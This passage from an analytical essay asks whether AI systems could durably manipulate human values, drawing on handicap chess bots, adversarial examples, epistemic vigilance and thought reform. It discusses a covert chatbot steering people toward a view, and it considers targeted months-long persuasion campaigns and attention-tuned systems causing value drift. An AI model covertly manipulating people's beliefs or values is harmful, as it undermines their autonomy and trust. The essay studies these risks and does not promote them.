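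In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, describes how the team built them. The team trained each bot on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a strong network played with the handicap against networks that imitate human players. When a bot looks ahead during a game, it also calculates as if its opponent will keep playing like a person. This is a search guided by a predictive model of people, much like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used for their reward games.

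According to Lichess, the website that hosts them, the bots avoid exchanging pieces even when this worsens their position, and they choose unusual pawn formations that people have little experience with. Kaufman points out that avoiding exchanges would make sense against any opponent, because having 8 pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. Some of the bots' play is therefore good handicap strategy, even though it looks like exploitation of human weakness.

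Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches between Leela Chess Zero and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. For slow games, the best evidence is a prize event in November 2025 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot moved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers another handicap, in which the bot gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight.

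| The bot's handicap | Size in pawns | Fast games | Rating needed for an even match in slow games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Beat Nakamura 14–2 | about 2600 |
| Rook | 4 | Beat Nakamura 9.5–4.5 | about 2400 |
| Queen for a knight | 5 | Lost 14–20 to Jeffery Xiong; no one else managed an even score | no estimate |
| Two knights | 6 | Lost test games to an international master | about 2000 |
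| Queen | 8 | Drew with Nakamura in even faster games | no estimate |

The ratings are on the international chess federation's scale, where the best players are around 2800 and 2400 is typical of an international master, the title below grandmaster. They are the team's estimates, and the one for two knights is little more than a guess. By these estimates, the bot loses about 200 rating points for each extra pawn of handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a much lower figure, about 70 points, for handicaps of two or more pieces, so the exact rate is uncertain.

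The human's thinking time matters at least as much. Playing without a rook, the bot had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses in fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. In slower games in Jerusalem, it had 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. The difference is nearly 600 points, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent normally scores about 97%. Most of that difference would also appear between people playing fast and slow chess, but the team thinks the handicap makes it somewhat larger.

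The bots' results in public games probably overstate their strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of those games, suggests that people stop or choose a smaller handicap once they start winning, but keep playing while they lose. They may also copy the bot's fast pace. One commenter who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess played a bot that started without its bishops and knights, and won after nine tries. Once a few more pieces were off the board, the bot had so few possible moves that the player could check that each one was safe.

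The bots can therefore overcome a large disadvantage when they have many moves to choose from and a hurried opponent, but they lose much of their edge when the position is simple or the opponent has time to think. A persuader probably faces similar limits. The covert chatbot had few options because it could mention basic income only when the topic came up naturally, and someone who can sleep on a decision has more time to think than a chess player.

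The chess results also differ from the attack on KataGo because the bot in Jerusalem won through complicated tactics that a master could usually spot with enough time. When the bot played without a rook, everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accurate play, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. No one has found an equivalent of the ring attack that works on humans, a strategy that reliably beats grandmasters but loses to amateurs. Training against imitations of people might have produced one if it were easy to find, but the team started from networks that already played well, which made bizarre strategies less likely.

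A chess player who loses to a bot still wants to win the next game. The bots influence players' choices within a game but don't change their values.

### Why lasting exploits may not exist

Part of the case against lasting exploits is evolutionary, since people have always lived among others who would gain from deceiving them. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues used the term *epistemic vigilance* for the abilities that help people decide whom and what to believe. People consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a message fits what they already know. Without such checks, listening would often have done people more harm than good, and they would have stopped doing it.

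Hugo Mercier, a member of that group, developed the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are much less gullible than most people think, and that most mass persuasion fails. He also argues that exhaustion or distraction doesn't leave a person open to any message, because people who can't evaluate a message properly tend to reject it.

This fits the low number of lasting conversions in the Chinese prisons. But people evolved their vigilance to deal with other people, who have limited time and knowledge. A language model that makes dozens of plausible claims in ten minutes is new to them, much as painted knitting needles were new to gull chicks. Vigilance also applies only to messages, so it doesn't protect against flashing lights.

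Readers of Richard Ngo's short story "Trojan Sky" debated other limits in the comments. In the story, hidden enemies have put patterns in the night sky and on the skins of snakes, and looking at them for a few minutes can overwrite a person's mind. One reader thought a weaker form of this was possible, citing an estimate that the eyes send the brain about 8 million bits per second, or 2.4 billion in five minutes. The reader suggested that a sufficiently powerful mind could use those bits to push neurons into a new pattern of behaviour.

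Another reader replied that most of this information never influences what people do, because sight affects behaviour mainly through simple judgements about what something looks like, which contain far fewer bits. This reader also expected an exploit like those that fool networks to fail on a different person, from a different angle or perhaps in a different mood. Hypnosis wears off because the brain tends to return to its usual state, and a self-sustaining implanted change would have to be very precise.

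The same reader raised an objection based on transfer. Images that fool many different networks tend to look more reasonable to people. An image that works on very different systems probably does so because of something any good viewer would notice, rather than an accident of how one brain is wired.

An attacker would therefore have to search a particular brain to find an input that depends on its quirks. An input that works on everyone probably has a meaning that everyone can recognize, which makes it closer to normal persuasion. But people also share mechanisms that have nothing to do with meaning, so an input might affect many people without having a recognizable meaning. Flicker exploits one of these mechanisms in people with photosensitive epilepsy, though it causes a seizure rather than giving them a new goal.

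A reader familiar with computer security asked about this gap. Advertisements give the brain information that it processes normally, whereas the snakes in the story take over the processing itself. The reader wanted a real example of such a takeover, but the discussion produced only weak ones. One was a very low sound, about 19 Hz, that supposedly causes dread. Another was cults, but their members still behave like people with unusual priorities, and cults have far more time and control than a pattern on a snake does.

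### Why the limits may not hold

Most of these arguments describe practical obstacles, and none proves that a lasting exploit is impossible. Past persuaders could not reset a person and try again, so their failures are weak evidence about what a search using digital copies of people could find.

KataGo is also a partial counterexample to the argument from evolution. It learned from more than 56 million games against itself, with both sides playing to win, which should have exposed its weaknesses. It kept a serious one because the ring attack never came up in those games. People have faced a much greater variety of manipulators, so their defences should have fewer gaps, but they may still fail against a strategy that nobody has tried.

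A search with unlimited trials might still fail, because testing on digital copies of people would make an existing exploit much easier to find but couldn't create a weakness that people don't have. One reader of "Trojan Sky" supposed that the enemies' attacks were clumsy because the enemies received so little feedback from the ground. Ngo replied that the enemies could experiment on simulated humans, and that he had instead imagined that overwriting a mind through a brief image was very hard.

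Many small changes might also add up to a large one if they fade slowly enough. Suppose an influence shifts someone's attitude by one unit every month, and a fixed share of the total fades between shifts. The total then levels off at 1 divided by that share. If 60% fades each month, roughly the rate in the first month after one persuasion experiment, the total never exceeds about 1.7 units. If 5% fades, it approaches 20.

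A small permanent effect would matter even more. If 14% of each push never faded, five years of monthly pushes would leave 60 × 0.14 = 8.4 units. This assumes the sixtieth push works as well as the first, which seems unlikely after the person has heard the same arguments many times. No one has measured how repeated influence on values accumulates.

### One input, a long campaign or slow drift

The most extreme possibility is a single input that rewrites the values of anyone who encounters it. Nearly every objection applies here. Minds differ, the effect would have to last without reinforcement, and an input that worked on everyone would probably have an ordinary meaning. Vigilance would protect people less against an image that carries no message, but there is no sign that such an image exists. If an attacker found one and used it widely, the attack would be fixed, so people could warn one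 another to avoid it. The villagers in Ngo's story survive by teaching their children never to look at the night sky.

A campaign tailored to one person over several months is more plausible. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on the experiments with altered photographs, describes targeted manipulation as one of his largest fears about AI. He said he sometimes scrolled through Twitter for two hours, even though its algorithm only rearranged existing posts. He worried about what a system could do if it generated video, sound and text specifically for his brain.

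Differences between minds offer little protection, because the attacker would adapt the campaign to them. It also matters less that changes fade, because the attacker can keep reinforcing them. Vigilance, outside friendships and the difficulty of measuring values remain obstacles. The chess bots show how strong a responsive opponent can be over many moves, but a person can stop using an app, while a chess player who leaves the board loses. The bots also use a model of people in general, and personalizing political arguments has so far brought only small gains, so it is unclear how much an attacker would gain by modelling one person in detail.

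Thought reform, the closest historical case, produced few lasting converts, even though its practitioners had far more control over people's lives than a modern attacker would. The attacker could partly make up for this by approaching millions of people and continuing only with those who responded.

Slow drift in a society's values requires the least capable optimizer. Systems that companies tune for attention or approval could cause it without anyone intending to change values. A small average effect on many people would be enough, so differences between minds don't matter much. Vigilance may also help less, because a feed could gradually change what someone spends time on without arguing for anything.

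Fading is still a serious objection to drift, but a weaker one when everyone's values are changing than when one person's are. Someone who leaves a cult may go back to their earlier values partly because family and old friends still hold them. If everyone's values are moving in the same direction, other people no longer pull anyone back. They would instead help the new values last, since Schein's point is that new attitudes last when people at home support them.

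Drift would also be the hardest outcome to detect. Values change from one generation to the next for many reasons. Researchers can randomly assign individuals to use a chatbot or not, but people assigned not to use it would still talk to those who do, so comparing the two groups would miss part of the effect. Assigning whole towns or schools would capture more of the social influence, but a useful experiment might have to run for years.
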